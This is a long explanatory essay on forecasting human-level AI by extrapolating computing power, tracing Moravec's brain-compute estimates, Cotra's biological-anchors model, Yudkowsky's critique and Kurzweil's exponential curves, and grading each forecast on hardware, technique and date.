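# Forecasting human-level AI from computing power: the method, its critics and their record

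## The question: can computing trends tell us when human-level AI will arrive?

Compute extrapolation forecasts when artificial intelligence (AI) will match human intelligence. A forecaster estimates how much computation human-level thinking takes, usually from what biologists know about the brain, and then extends the trend in computer hardware to the year when machines can supply that amount. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made such estimates from the 1970s onwards. The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized them, and in 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, turned the idea into a full statistical model in a long report. These forecasters most often try to date the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work that people can.

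The opposing camp holds that AGI depends mainly on knowing how to build it, and that trends in chip performance cannot show when someone will acquire that knowledge. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of AI, has argued this most persistently. Moravec, by contrast, thought that hardware set the pace. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec 1998) describes AI as improving about as fast as researchers get access to faster machines. In a published exchange with the economist Robin Hanson (Hanson and Moravec 1998), Moravec wrote that the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and John McCarthy had made "a giant mistake" in hoping to reach full intelligence by copying only conscious thought. He believed that most human cleverness is unconscious, and that reproducing it takes trillions of operations per second and a great store of knowledge.

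People who looked at the same evidence reached dates decades apart. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a blog essay on the dispute, gives the forecast in Cotra's report as a 10% chance of her target event by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Yudkowsky knew the same hardware curves and had seen the same AI systems, but he rejected her method. He expected AI sooner, even though he thought ideas mattered most. He once offered the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, but not entirely seriously. The difference affects funding. Open Philanthropy had about $20 billion at the time, probably most of the money in the field according to the essay, and a funder who expects AGI in 2030 has little reason to support research that won't produce results until 2045.

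### Units, trends and definitions

Computation is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is one arithmetic step, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. FLOP measures the total amount of computation, while FLOP/s measures the number of operations per second. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on Cotra's report. A machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s would need a little over three years to do this, and a thousand of them would need a little over a day. Because the numbers vary so widely, forecasters talk in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

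Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a steady rate, usually given as about every two years. Price-performance, the amount of computation a dollar buys, is more useful for forecasting when AGI will arrive, and writers in this debate often call it "Moore's law". The computation available to an AI project also depends on its budget, which changes over time. The retrospective multiplies how much money a company will spend by how much computation each dollar buys and by how long the company lets a single job run.

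A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, which connect simple units roughly as synapses connect neurons. Deep learning uses networks with many layers of these units. A training procedure sets the parameters. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, a lay summary of Cotra's report, gives the example of a network learning to tell dogs from cats. Engineers feed it a million labelled photographs, and after each guess the procedure adjusts the parameters to make the right answer more likely on similar pictures. He describes this as a brute-force and expensive alternative to programming. Its advantage is that nobody has to know how to write the instructions.

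Training therefore takes a large amount of computation once, while running the finished network takes far less per answer. Moravec compared computers with the brain's running speed, which gives a requirement in FLOP/s. In deep learning, training is the more demanding part, and its requirement is a total in FLOP. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, pointed out that a forecaster in 1988 had little reason to expect this. Most AI programs of that time did not have a long, separate training phase.

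Better algorithms can substitute for more hardware. A method that reaches the same performance with a tenth of the computation is one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress, and it makes any machine effectively ten times as powerful for that purpose. Forecasters multiply physical compute by this gain to get what they call effective compute.

A median forecast is the year by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance the event will have happened. It doesn't show the spread on either side, and small differences between medians rarely mean much. Summaries of Cotra's report, for example, give her median as 2050, 2052 or 2055. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) recalled it as roughly 2050, with about a 15% chance by 2036.

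Cotra forecast the arrival of transformative AI rather than AGI. *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”* (Muehlhauser, 2019) defines transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Either could arrive without the other. A system might do any intellectual task a person can do and still cost too much to change the economy, or a set of narrower systems might automate scientific research without any one of them being general. Muehlhauser added that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it.

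### The rising line and the falling line

For all their hostility, the two camps share a structure, and three functions are enough to write it down. Let H(t) be the hardware that an AI project can afford in year t. Let K(t) be what people know in that year about building AI. And let R(K) be the hardware that a project needs in order to build AGI, given that level of knowledge. Then AGI becomes possible in the first year when

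H(t) ≥ R(K(t)).

H rises over time. R falls as knowledge accumulates, because a builder who knows more needs less hardware. Yudkowsky named the same three factors in his 2021 essay and placed AGI at "the rising hardware line touching the falling hardware-required line". Karnofsky, who considered Cotra's method the best available, describes her date in nearly the same way but in dollars, as the point when AI labs can spend enough to train a model the size of a human brain on the hardest tasks people do.

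H looks like the easy part, but a forecaster still has to decide whose hardware counts. In 1998 Hanson asked Moravec why, if progress follows the computer on the median researcher's desk, we shouldn't fire most researchers and give the rest supercomputers. If progress follows the largest machine available to anyone in AI, the forecaster needs a different curve, because a thousand-dollar home computer can take decades to match the speed of a national supercomputer.

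Cotra and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about R. Cotra thought she could estimate it from biology, within very wide limits, and could also estimate how quickly it was falling. Yudkowsky thought that no one could know K or the function R, so no one could predict when the crossing would happen, though it was certain to come. He compared the compute forecasters to a man who looks for his keys under the streetlight because he can see there.

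The wait for AGI depends partly on how fast the computing requirement falls. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in 2000 a project can afford 10^15 FLOP, that AGI by the methods of 2000 would take 10^27 FLOP, and that the amount of computation a project can afford grows tenfold every 3.3 years, or doubles about every year. If the gap is G orders of magnitude, hardware gains a orders of magnitude a year and the requirement falls by b, the wait is G/(a + b) years. Here G is 12 and a is 0.3, so with a fixed requirement (b = 0) the wait is 12/0.3, or 40 years.

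| Assumption about the requirement R | Year the lines meet |
|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP, never falls | 2040 |
| 10^30 FLOP, never falls | 2050 |
| 10^24 FLOP, never falls | 2030 |
| 10^27 FLOP in 2000, falls tenfold every ten years | 2030 |
| 10^27 FLOP in 2000, falls tenfold every two years | 2015 |
| No method works at any scale until someone has the key idea in 2060; 10^27 FLOP after that | 2060 |

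The first three rows show the compute forecaster's best argument, that a thousandfold mistake about the brain moves the date by only ten years either way. Yudkowsky gives this defence to an imaginary Moravec, who remarks that three orders of magnitude are just ten years of Moore's law. The ten-year figure assumes that hardware doubles every year. A factor of a thousand is about ten doublings, so if hardware doubles every two years, the same mistake moves the date by twenty years.

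The lower rows illustrate the critic's argument. In these rows the forecaster predicts the hardware trend exactly, and in the fourth and fifth rows also has the exact requirement for the year 2000. The answer still moves from 2040 to 2015 depending on how fast R falls, which the forecaster doesn't know. In the last row, the date depends only on when somebody has the necessary idea, because by 2060 the project can afford a million times more computing power than it needs.

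Cotra considered both possibilities. Her draft, quoted in the 2026 retrospective, distinguishes steady improvement in existing methods, which lowers R gradually, from breakthroughs that bring the difficulty of training down from "impossible" to "broadly feasible", which lower it suddenly. According to *Grokking bioanchors*, a guide to the report by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, she also set aside 10% of her probability for the case in which all her biological estimates fall well short of what AGI needs. One admirer, in a comment under Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), claimed that the framework assumes almost nothing. Someone who thinks that data is the real bottleneck, for example, can start with a much higher requirement and let it fall at whatever rate data collection improves. This is correct, but Yudkowsky was complaining about this same flexibility,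 because a framework that accommodates any view of R gets its dates from the numbers the user puts in for R.

The history of Cotra's own model supports this. The retrospective traces the median forecast through several related calculations, starting at 2053. In 2023 Tom Davidson added a term for AI speeding up its own development and got 2043. In 2025 John Crox put Epoch AI's measured growth rates into Davidson's version and got 2030. Most of the last correction came from algorithmic progress, the part of the model Cotra had said she spent the least time on.

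The insight-focused argument can be used to support either later or earlier dates. Karnofsky says the objection he hears most often is that present methods cannot reason as people do, however large the network, so human-level AI must wait for fundamentally new ideas. He answers that this makes the forecast too early only if researchers cannot find those ideas within the several decades it covers, and that a field with so much money and talent will look for whatever is missing. He concedes that Cotra's method treats computing power as the bottleneck, when a developer also needs some way to give the AI a vast number of attempts at the task, which could be prohibitively hard. Yudkowsky used the same premise to argue for earlier dates, because researchers look for methods that need less computing power, and over thirty years they will probably find one that the forecaster never considered.

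### Three tests for a forecast

It helps to grade each forecaster separately on hardware, technique and the date, because a single verdict of right or wrong hides most of what is interesting in this record. The hardware test is whether computing power, and the money spent on it, followed the path the forecaster expected. The technique test is whether AI advanced by the kind of method the forecaster had in mind or a different one took over.

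One person can get very different grades. Someone may predict to the year when a supercomputer will match the brain's operations per second, then find that nobody knows what to run on it. Someone else may overestimate the computing power required, underestimate the speed of algorithmic progress, and still land on the right year by luck. The critics need grading too, but this is harder because a person who says that AGI cannot be dated has offered no date to check. They did, however, make claims about technique that can be compared with what happened. Yudkowsky wrote in 2021 that a model with GPT's design, scaled up to the size of a brain, would mostly level off not far beyond GPT-3.

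Nobody can yet score a forecast on the third test if its date is still ahead. This applies to Cotra's median and to newer predictions, such as that of Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (Tom's Guide, 2026) reports an interview in which he put AGI two to three years away. In December 2025 he had said five to ten years.

People also disagree about whether human-level AI has already arrived. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally agreed. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), a review by the AGI Society, a scholarly association, noted that neither man gave a definition or threshold and that researchers have no generally accepted test. Musser interviewed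 people on both sides that month for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google dates AGI to the first large language models, arguing that they were already general, though barely articulate. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who took up the term early, says that a truly intelligent system would learn from far less than the entire internet. In November, after the announcement of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that an Anthropic mathematician had produced with the company's model Claude, Elon Musk said that superintelligence had arrived. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that machines still cannot learn to drive in twenty hours, as a seventeen-year-old can, according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026).

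People dispute the measurements of AI progress as well as the definition of AGI. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argued in the same month that the popular trend lines rest on tidy benchmark tasks, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter real tasks than those lines imply. If he is right, even a forecaster with a clear definition of AGI could misjudge how close it is.

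Cotra's event is harder to declare prematurely, since a second industrial revolution ought to be visible in ordinary economic statistics, but for the same reason people may confirm it only years after the decisive system exists. A single outcome also can't completely refute a forecast given as probabilities. If transformative AI came in 2030, Cotra's forecast of 15% by 2036 would have allowed for it, but it would score worse than a forecast of 50% by the same date.

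## 1976–1998: Hans Moravec estimates the brain's computing power

In the early 1970s, as a student at Stanford, Moravec was trying to make a computer judge depth from pairs of images. His laboratory's PDP-10 mainframe was far too slow to do this in real time. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled concluding that if the computer could not manage one small part of seeing, it was much further from doing the work of a whole nervous system. His adviser, John McCarthy, believed that existing computers were fast enough and that AI needed theoretical breakthroughs.

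To measure the gap, Moravec estimated in 1974 that the brain performs about a trillion (10^12) switching operations per second. AI researchers' machines then ran at about one MIPS, or a million instructions per second, so they were short by a factor of a million. Moravec's colleagues thought the figure horribly pessimistic, but he disagreed because transistor prices were falling a hundredfold every decade and Intel was starting to put a whole computer on one chip. He reckoned that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could connect a million such chips in about ten years for a few billion dollars, and that researchers could develop the algorithms on the machine as it grew.

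### The millionfold gap

Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, made the case at length and calculated the gap between brain and computer in two ways, beginning with sight. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated an image as a million points. He took the visual cortex to be a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one simple operation, such as finding an edge, so each image would go through about a thousand operations. At ten images a second, the visual system performs 10^6 × 10^3 × 10, or 10^10, point-operations a second. A carefully hand-written program on the PDP-10 took 160 seconds to apply one operation to a million points, or about 6,000 point-operations a second, which made the visual system 1.6 million times faster. He divided this by ten because a program need not apply every operation to every part of a picture, and concluded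 that human vision alone was worth about 100,000 PDP-10s.

For the whole brain, Moravec used information theory, measuring computing power by how many different states a system can reach in a given time. He assumed 40 billion neurons, each either firing or not and able to change once a millisecond. This gives 40 × 10^12 bits per second, against at most 10^7 for the PDP-10, a difference he called about a millionfold.

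Moravec based his forecast on falling prices. The cost of an electronic function had fallen tenfold every five years. He expected it to fall a hundredfold in the next five, because manufacturers were about to put processors into stoves, washing machines and cars, and then tenfold every five years as before. In 1976 a thousand dollars bought a small computer somewhat weaker than a PDP-10, and by his estimate a million of these would match a person. He projected that by 1986 a million dollars would buy as much computing power as those million machines.

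Moravec knew that a fast computer does nothing by itself, but he argued from the history of flight that power should come before theory. Inventors without strong enough engines struggled with aerodynamics, and engineers refined their theory of lift only after they had some bad aeroplanes to study. "With enough power anything will fly," he wrote. He thought faster machines would let researchers try schemes that had needed too much computing power, and learn from the results. He was also optimistic because octopuses, crows and whales had evolved considerable intelligence along separate lines, so he thought it could not be that hard to build.

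McCarthy doubted that even a billionfold increase in computing power would be enough with the ideas then available. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he also noted that on Moravec's own numbers a PDP-10 could fully process one picture in 160,000 seconds, or less than two days. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so McCarthy argued that if brute force could solve vision, Moravec ought to be able to show it on a single still picture. This is a good objection, because a slow computer can run any program that a fast one can, given enough memory and time. But it doesn't answer Moravec's point about experiment. A researcher who waits two days for each picture can't compare many programs, and Moravec expected the field to find the right programs by comparing them.

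### From the retina to the whole brain

By the mid-1980s nobody had funded an AI Apollo programme, and Moravec decided to redo his estimate for a book. *Mind Children* (Moravec, 1988) compared the useful work done by nervous tissue and computers instead of counting neuron switches. He took one piece of nervous tissue whose job scientists understand, worked out how much computing a program needs to do the same job, and scaled that up to the whole brain.

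The piece he chose was the retina, the sheet of nerve cells at the back of the eye. It detects light, but it also compares neighbouring points and successive moments, and sends the brain signals about edges and movement. Robot vision programs do much the same. The 1998 paper, *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, has the fullest version of the calculation:

1. The optic nerve's million fibres each report on one patch of the image, and the retina handles about ten images a second. It therefore makes about ten million edge or motion detections per second.
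2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one such detection.
3. A computer that matches the retina must therefore run at 10^7 × 100 = 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
4. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so it is worth about 10^14 instructions per second, or 100 million MIPS.

In 1988 Moravec used the same figure of a billion operations per second for the retina but scaled it by the number of neurons. This gave a factor of 10,000 and an estimate of 10^13 operations per second for the brain. Ten years later he scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. He reasoned that evolution can build two small neurons or one large one with the same material and energy, so it should maximize the computing done per unit of volume. That change alone multiplied the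 estimate by ten.

Moravec's method doesn't depend on knowing what happens inside each neuron, which is an advantage over counting neurons or synapses. A commenter suggested that microtubules, tiny structures inside each neuron, might also compute, which would raise the brain's total at least a hundredfold. Moravec replied that he had measured the retina's output as a whole, so his figure already included whatever happens inside its cells, unless the retina is doing something that nobody suspects. For the same reason, the estimate is too low for simulating a brain neuron by neuron. It allows each neuron only 1,000 instructions a second, which he said was probably not enough to imitate a real one. He assumed efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons accomplish together.

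The last step is much weaker than the others. Moravec described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, or at most 0.05 cubic centimetres, so his dimensions fit any brain-to-retina ratio from 30,000 upwards. The bigger problem is that the rest of the brain may not resemble the retina. Anders Sandberg raised this in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), the exchange with Hanson and others that the journal published. He wrote that the retina has to be flat, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that may compute much more. Treating columns of about 100 neurons as the basic units, he assumed 10^8 columns, 10^14 links between them and 100 signals a second on each link. This gave 10^16 operations per second for the cortex, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Moravec answered that the error could go either way. His figure would be too high if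 evolution had perfected the retina more than other tissue because vision matters so much, and too low if the need to keep the retina thin and transparent had held it back.

With the 100 billion neurons that Moravec used in 1998, the brain has a thousand times as many neurons as the retina, and the 1988 method gives a requirement of only 10^12 operations per second. Reasonable versions of the calculation therefore range from 10^12 to 10^16, a gap of about thirteen doublings of computing power. That amounts to about thirteen years if hardware doubles every year and more than twenty-five if it doubles every two.

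Moravec used chess to check his estimate. In 1997 Deep Blue, IBM's chess machine, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. It examined 200 million positions a second, which would have taken an ordinary computer about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for a whole brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, and concluded that the result supported his estimate. But nobody had measured that fraction independently. Sandberg's figure of 10^16 would imply that Kasparov used about one part in 3,000, which sounds no less plausible. The match could count only against an estimate that put the whole brain below Deep Blue.

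Moravec also checked his estimate against the brain's memory capacity. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses stores about one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes. Computers have generally had about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS, which again suggests 100 million MIPS. The two estimates agree closely, but the byte per synapse was a guess, and the ratio in computers reflects how long people will wait for a program to run.

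### Thirty years at one MIPS

Moravec's view that hardware sets the pace of AI had to account for why the field made so little progress between 1960 and 1990, when general computing power, by his account, grew a hundred thousandfold. His answer was that the power available to a typical AI program had stayed at about one MIPS.

In the 1950s the few AI centres had the largest computers of the day, such as the IBM 704, which ran at a good fraction of a MIPS. Enthusiasm then cooled and money got tighter. Laboratories spent the 1970s on PDP-10s, which ran at just under one MIPS. In the early 1980s many groups bought a Vax for $100,000, and in the mid-1980s individual researchers got their own Sun workstations for about $10,000, but both machines still ran at about one MIPS. As prices fell, the field had bought more machines for more people rather than faster ones. Moravec blamed this partly on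 a lingering belief that the early computers should have been powerful enough.

After 1990 the power available to individual programs doubled every year, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998. Programs began to read printed text and recognize speech, and robots drove across the country. In 1996 a program called EQP proved an algebra conjecture that mathematicians had been unable to settle for sixty years, after running for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer. Chess was Moravec's best comparison, because manufacturers had lent chess programmers their fastest machines for publicity all along. Chess programs improved steadily through the decades when the rest of AI stalled.

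Besides asking which researcher's computer should count, Hanson objected mainly that Moravec had picked convenient examples. Many AI researchers had avoided chess, speech and image recognition because they expected computing power to limit them. They had chosen problems where they thought a program was limited by how much it knew, and Moravec had given no evidence that faster machines would help there. Hanson also asked about the Connection Machine, a parallel supercomputer that some AI groups owned before 1990. Moravec replied that he had used one, but its processors communicated so slowly that he never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it, when his desktop workstation already gave him 20. This was a fair answer about the Connection Machine, but it didn't address the objection about knowledge. Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if someone gave a few researchers 100 trillion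 operations per second overnight. Under current conditions, he still thought computing power was "the pacing factor for AI".

He then described a small model with 1,000 AI researchers who each cost $100,000 a year and use a 100-MIPS workstation that costs the same. He assumed that human-level AI needs 10^8 MIPS and that the price of computing halves every year. The workstations reach 10^8 MIPS in about year 20. If the funder dismisses half the researchers and spends the savings on better machines, the date moves to year 19. If only ten researchers remain, each with a $10 million supercomputer, the hardware is ready in year 14. Each scenario depends on the remaining researchers making all the necessary discoveries in time. Moravec doubted that ten people could, since he expected AI to take an immense amount of trial and error.

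Moravec accepted that knowledge would take work to acquire, but he assumed that it, K(t) in the earlier formula, would be ready whenever the hardware, H(t), was. He reasoned that evolution had produced human intelligence in no more than about 10^18 survival experiments, and that engineers had already repeated much of its work far faster. Hanson replied that a complete model would have to specify how many trials AI needs, what each one costs, and how the number of trials grows with the number of researchers. Moravec had no figures for these, so year 20 in his model is only a date for the hardware.

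### Which date did he predict?

Moravec's 1988 book gives two hardware dates, and the later dispute comes from reading them as one forecast. Moravec wrote that, if the trend in computing continued, a $10 million supercomputer would supply his estimated 10 trillion operations per second before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer would do so by 2030. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky had an imaginary Moravec announce strong AI for "2010 or thereabouts" and treated the failure of that forecast as a warning about the whole method.

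Several readers objected, including Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman, who both work on AI risk, and the pseudonymous essayist gwern. They said Yudkowsky had mistaken the supercomputer milestone for a prediction of AI, while the book predicted human equivalence in about forty years, or around 2028. They also cited the 1998 paper, where Moravec expected human-level machines only when the hardware became cheap. Yudkowsky replied that the paper might be a revision, because the earlier prediction had started to look less likely in the ten years between the book and the paper.

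He is right that a 1998 text cannot prove what Moravec meant in 1988, and neither can Moravec's own recollections from 2004, but the passages from the book are enough. Human equivalence in forty years fits the personal-computer date of 2030 well and doesn't fit a prediction of strong AI in 2010. The forty years may refer to affordable hardware rather than to finished machines. Elsewhere in the book, Moravec imagined working "in half a century" alongside robots that would reason far better than people. Together, these passages put his 1988 forecast for human-level machines at roughly 2028 to 2038.

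Moravec (1978), in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, had already argued by analogy with evolution that truly smart machines ought to exist by 2010. Yudkowsky was not the first to confuse Moravec's hardware dates with his dates for human-level AI. Atkins (1999), in *Re: Hans Moravec*, a message to a mailing list, compared the two hardware dates from the 1988 book with 2040, the date Moravec was by then giving for human-level intelligence. He concluded that Moravec had pushed back his forecast for AI by ten to thirty years in about a decade. The 2040 date comes from Moravec (1999), in *Robot*, which also predicts that machines will surpass people by 2050.

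| Written | Brain's operations per second | When the hardware arrives | When human-level machines arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | In about ten years, with an Apollo-scale effort | No date |
| 1976 | About a million PDP-10s | 1986, for $1 million | No date |
| 1978 | No figure | No date | 2010 |
| 1988 | 10^13 | Before 2010 for $10 million; by 2030 for $1,000 | About 2028 to 2038 |
| 1998 | 10^14 | Home computers before 2030 | "Around 2020" in a reply to a reader |
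| 1999 | 10^14 | $1,000 computer by about 2030 | 2040 |

Atkins had a point about the slippage, even if only Moravec's dates for human-level machines are compared. From 1988 to 1999 his forecast moved from about 2028 to 2040, while his estimate of the computing power required rose tenfold. The 1998 row is harder to fit into the pattern. Moravec told a reader that he was happy to work patiently "towards AI around 2020" instead of campaigning for an expensive crash programme that might bring it a few years sooner. He said this in a discussion, and in the paper itself he expected slower progress. There he compared computing power to a flood rising over a landscape of human abilities, with arithmetic in the lowlands and hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks, and he thought the water would cover the peaks within another fifty years.

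### How well did he do?

His 1976 hardware forecast was far too optimistic. He expected a million dollars to buy a million small computers by 1986. By his own later account, a one-MIPS personal computer still cost about $1,000 in 1990, roughly a thousand times his forecast price. Part of the reason is that he expected computing to become a thousand times cheaper in a decade, but the long-run data in the 1998 paper show that this had been taking about twenty years.

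Moravec's 1988 forecast was very good. Yudkowsky, a critic of the method, wrote that Moravec "just about nailed" the supercomputer date and put the actual year at 2008. Supercomputers probably reached the milestone earlier. Moravec noted that several had passed 10 trillion operations per second by the early 2000s, and that Virginia Tech had done so in 2004 by linking 1,100 Apple computers for about $6 million. The $10 million machine he had forecast for before 2010 therefore existed six years early and at a lower price. The personal-computer milestone also came early if specialized chips count. Nvidia rated its GeForce RTX 3080 graphics card, launched at $699 in 2020, at nearly 30 trillion operations per second, though the card reaches such speeds only on calculations that it can do in parallel.

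Moravec misjudged who would buy the computing. In the 1998 paper he asked why anyone would tie up a twenty-million-dollar machine to produce one artificial human when millions of real ones were available cheaply, and he concluded that AI would have to wait until its hardware cost about as much as a home computer. AI companies have since spent far more than twenty million dollars on single training runs, because they can copy the finished model and sell it to millions of customers. Moravec had foreseen that copying would be possible. In his exchange with Hanson he even considered that "Microsoft or someone else" might give its researchers far more computing power, but he expected that to speed up the work only somewhat.

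Moravec's record on technique is mixed. He correctly expected learning to displace hand-written rules as computers got faster. He explained that the best programs at one MIPS were finely crafted by hand, but a program at 100 MIPS has so many adjustable parameters that a learning procedure sets them better than an overworked programmer can. This had already happened in text and speech recognition, he noted. But he did not expect neural networks to become the dominant kind of learning. He told Sandberg that the brain has to use large numbers of slow components, while robots have fast processors that can work through long sequences of steps, so more specialized methods seemed "much superior" for robots. Modern AI systems are large neural networks that run on chips built to do huge numbers of simple operations in parallel, which is closer to the brain's arrangement than to the one he favoured.

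He also expected intelligence to develop from the bottom up, through robots. Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, compared the best computer-controlled robots of the day to simple invertebrates, and hoped that a thousandfold increase in power over the next decade would give robots reptile-like senses and movement. By 1998 he had moved lizard-like competence to 2010. He expected human abilities to follow as commercial robots repeated the stages of animal evolution. He thought hardware mattered most for sensing. In *Ripples and Puddles* he accepted that the belief that hardware was sufficient could seem plausible for reasoning, but called it preposterous for sensing, since eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data every second. AI systems instead learned to write and converse from text, and were fluent well before robots could do ordinary housework. This also contradicts his flood metaphor,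 in which conversation on any subject was among the last abilities to be submerged.

Moravec's dates account for the computation needed to run a mind but not to train one. Critics often say he ignored training, but he did discuss it. His 1998 paper describes manufacturers using supercomputers with perhaps 1,000 times the power of a robot's own computer to process large sets of examples, then copying the results into every robot. He also observed that developers of text and speech programs had spent months or years on training. He never calculated a total, but together these remarks imply a machine of 10^17 operations per second running for something like a year, or about 3 × 10^24 operations. That is about ten times the roughly 3 × 10^23 operations used to train GPT-3.

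Moravec's date can't be judged yet, because the years from 2028 to 2040 are still ahead. The 2010 date that Yudkowsky attributed to him was wrong, but the book's forecast did not depend on it. Karnofsky has called the 1988 forecast impressive for a prediction made decades ahead. Moravec's remark about 2020 can already be judged, but the verdict depends on the definition of AGI. The remark was wrong by most people's standards, but Agüera y Arcas counts the first large language models as general, and by that definition Moravec was almost exactly right.

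## 1990–2026: Ray Kurzweil's exponential curves and how his predictions were graded

Ray Kurzweil came to forecasting as an inventor of text recognition, speech recognition and music synthesizers. He decided that most inventions fail because their timing is wrong, so around 1980 he began collecting data on technology to design products for the world that would exist when he finished them. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) recalls being surprised by how smooth the curves in the data were. He based four books on them: *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). His best-known forecasts are human-level AI by 2029 and an event he calls the Singularity by 2045.

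### One curve through five technologies

Kurzweil's measure is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, which he traced back to the machines that processed the 1890 US census. In an essay on the website Edge, he listed five technologies that carried the curve through the twentieth century: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Each improved quickly and then approached a physical limit, which gave engineers a strong reason to develop the next. They turned to transistors, for example, when they could no longer shrink vacuum tubes. Moore's law describes only integrated circuits, so Kurzweil expected progress to continue after it ended, probably through three-dimensional chips. His argument is reasonable, but it relies on only four earlier transitions.

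He also argued that the growth rate itself was rising. According to his article in Scientific American's *Merging of Mind and Machine*, computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he was writing. He explained this with a small model in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his third book. Let V be computing power per dollar and W the knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumed that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V, because engineers use computers to design better ones. Together these assumptions give ordinary exponential growth. He then added that spending on computing grows exponentially too, at a rate k, which gives

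dW/dt = c·e^(kt)·W, so W = W₀·exp((c/k)·e^(kt)).

Here the exponent grows exponentially as well, and Kurzweil calls this double exponential growth. He fitted a curve of this kind to twentieth-century machines:

S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11),

where S is calculations per second per $1,000. The formula gives about one calculation a day for 1900, 2.5 billion a second for 2000 and 10^16 a second for 2023. The doubling time falls from four years to fourteen months to eleven months.

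### From the brain to 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil first estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying its hundred trillion connections by about 200 calculations a second each, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. In Edge's *The Singularity* he expected $1,000 to buy that much in about twenty years, and by 2001 he gave the year as 2023. In the 2005 book he lowered the estimate to 10^16, the power needed to reproduce what each brain region does, which is close to Moravec's approach with the retina. He put a detailed simulation of every neuron and connection at 10^19, and by his formula even that would cost $1,000 by about 2032. In the 2024 book he cut the estimate to about 10^14, the number Moravec had reached in 1998, mainly because neurons fire far less often than 200 times a second.

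The estimate fell by a factor of 200 in twenty-five years, but the date for human-level AI stayed at 2029. With the lower estimate of 10^14, the 2005 formula puts the $1,000 brain around 2017. If hardware determined the date, the forecast should have moved. A timeline in Computerwoche's *Ray Kurzweil it will be everything* also separates the two dates, with the $1,000 brain in 2020 and human-level machines only in 2030.

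Kurzweil allowed the years between the hardware date and 2029 for developing software. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction by a group that studies AI forecasts, quotes him calling hardware "necessary but not sufficient". He expected the rest to come from reverse-engineering the brain. He argued that scanning tools were doubling their resolution every year, that databases of brain scans were doubling about as fast, and that working models followed soon after the data. He concluded that researchers would have the software of intelligence by the end of the 2020s.

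This was an attempt to plot a growth curve for K(t), the knowledge that Moravec had assumed would be ready on time, but it isn't convincing. Scans and databases can be measured, but nobody has a unit for understanding, and AI Impacts notes that Kurzweil never compared the growth of understanding with that of hardware or measured it in years. In *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2002) complained that Kurzweil would not admit that a general theory of intelligence might shorten the route. He thought Kurzweil stuck to copying the brain because it was easier to defend to an audience.

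By 2029, Kurzweil means an AI that can "do everything that any human being can do", in the words that *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes. This is a stricter standard than most definitions of AGI. The 2045 date comes from a separate calculation, which AI Impacts lays out from the book:

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys about 10^17 calculations per second.
2. The world by then spends at least $10^12 a year on computing, a billion times as much, so each year's new machines add 10^26 calculations per second.
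3. Ten billion human brains at 10^16 each also come to 10^26, so one year's production equals all of humanity.
4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 buys 10^26 by itself, and one year's production is a billion times humanity.

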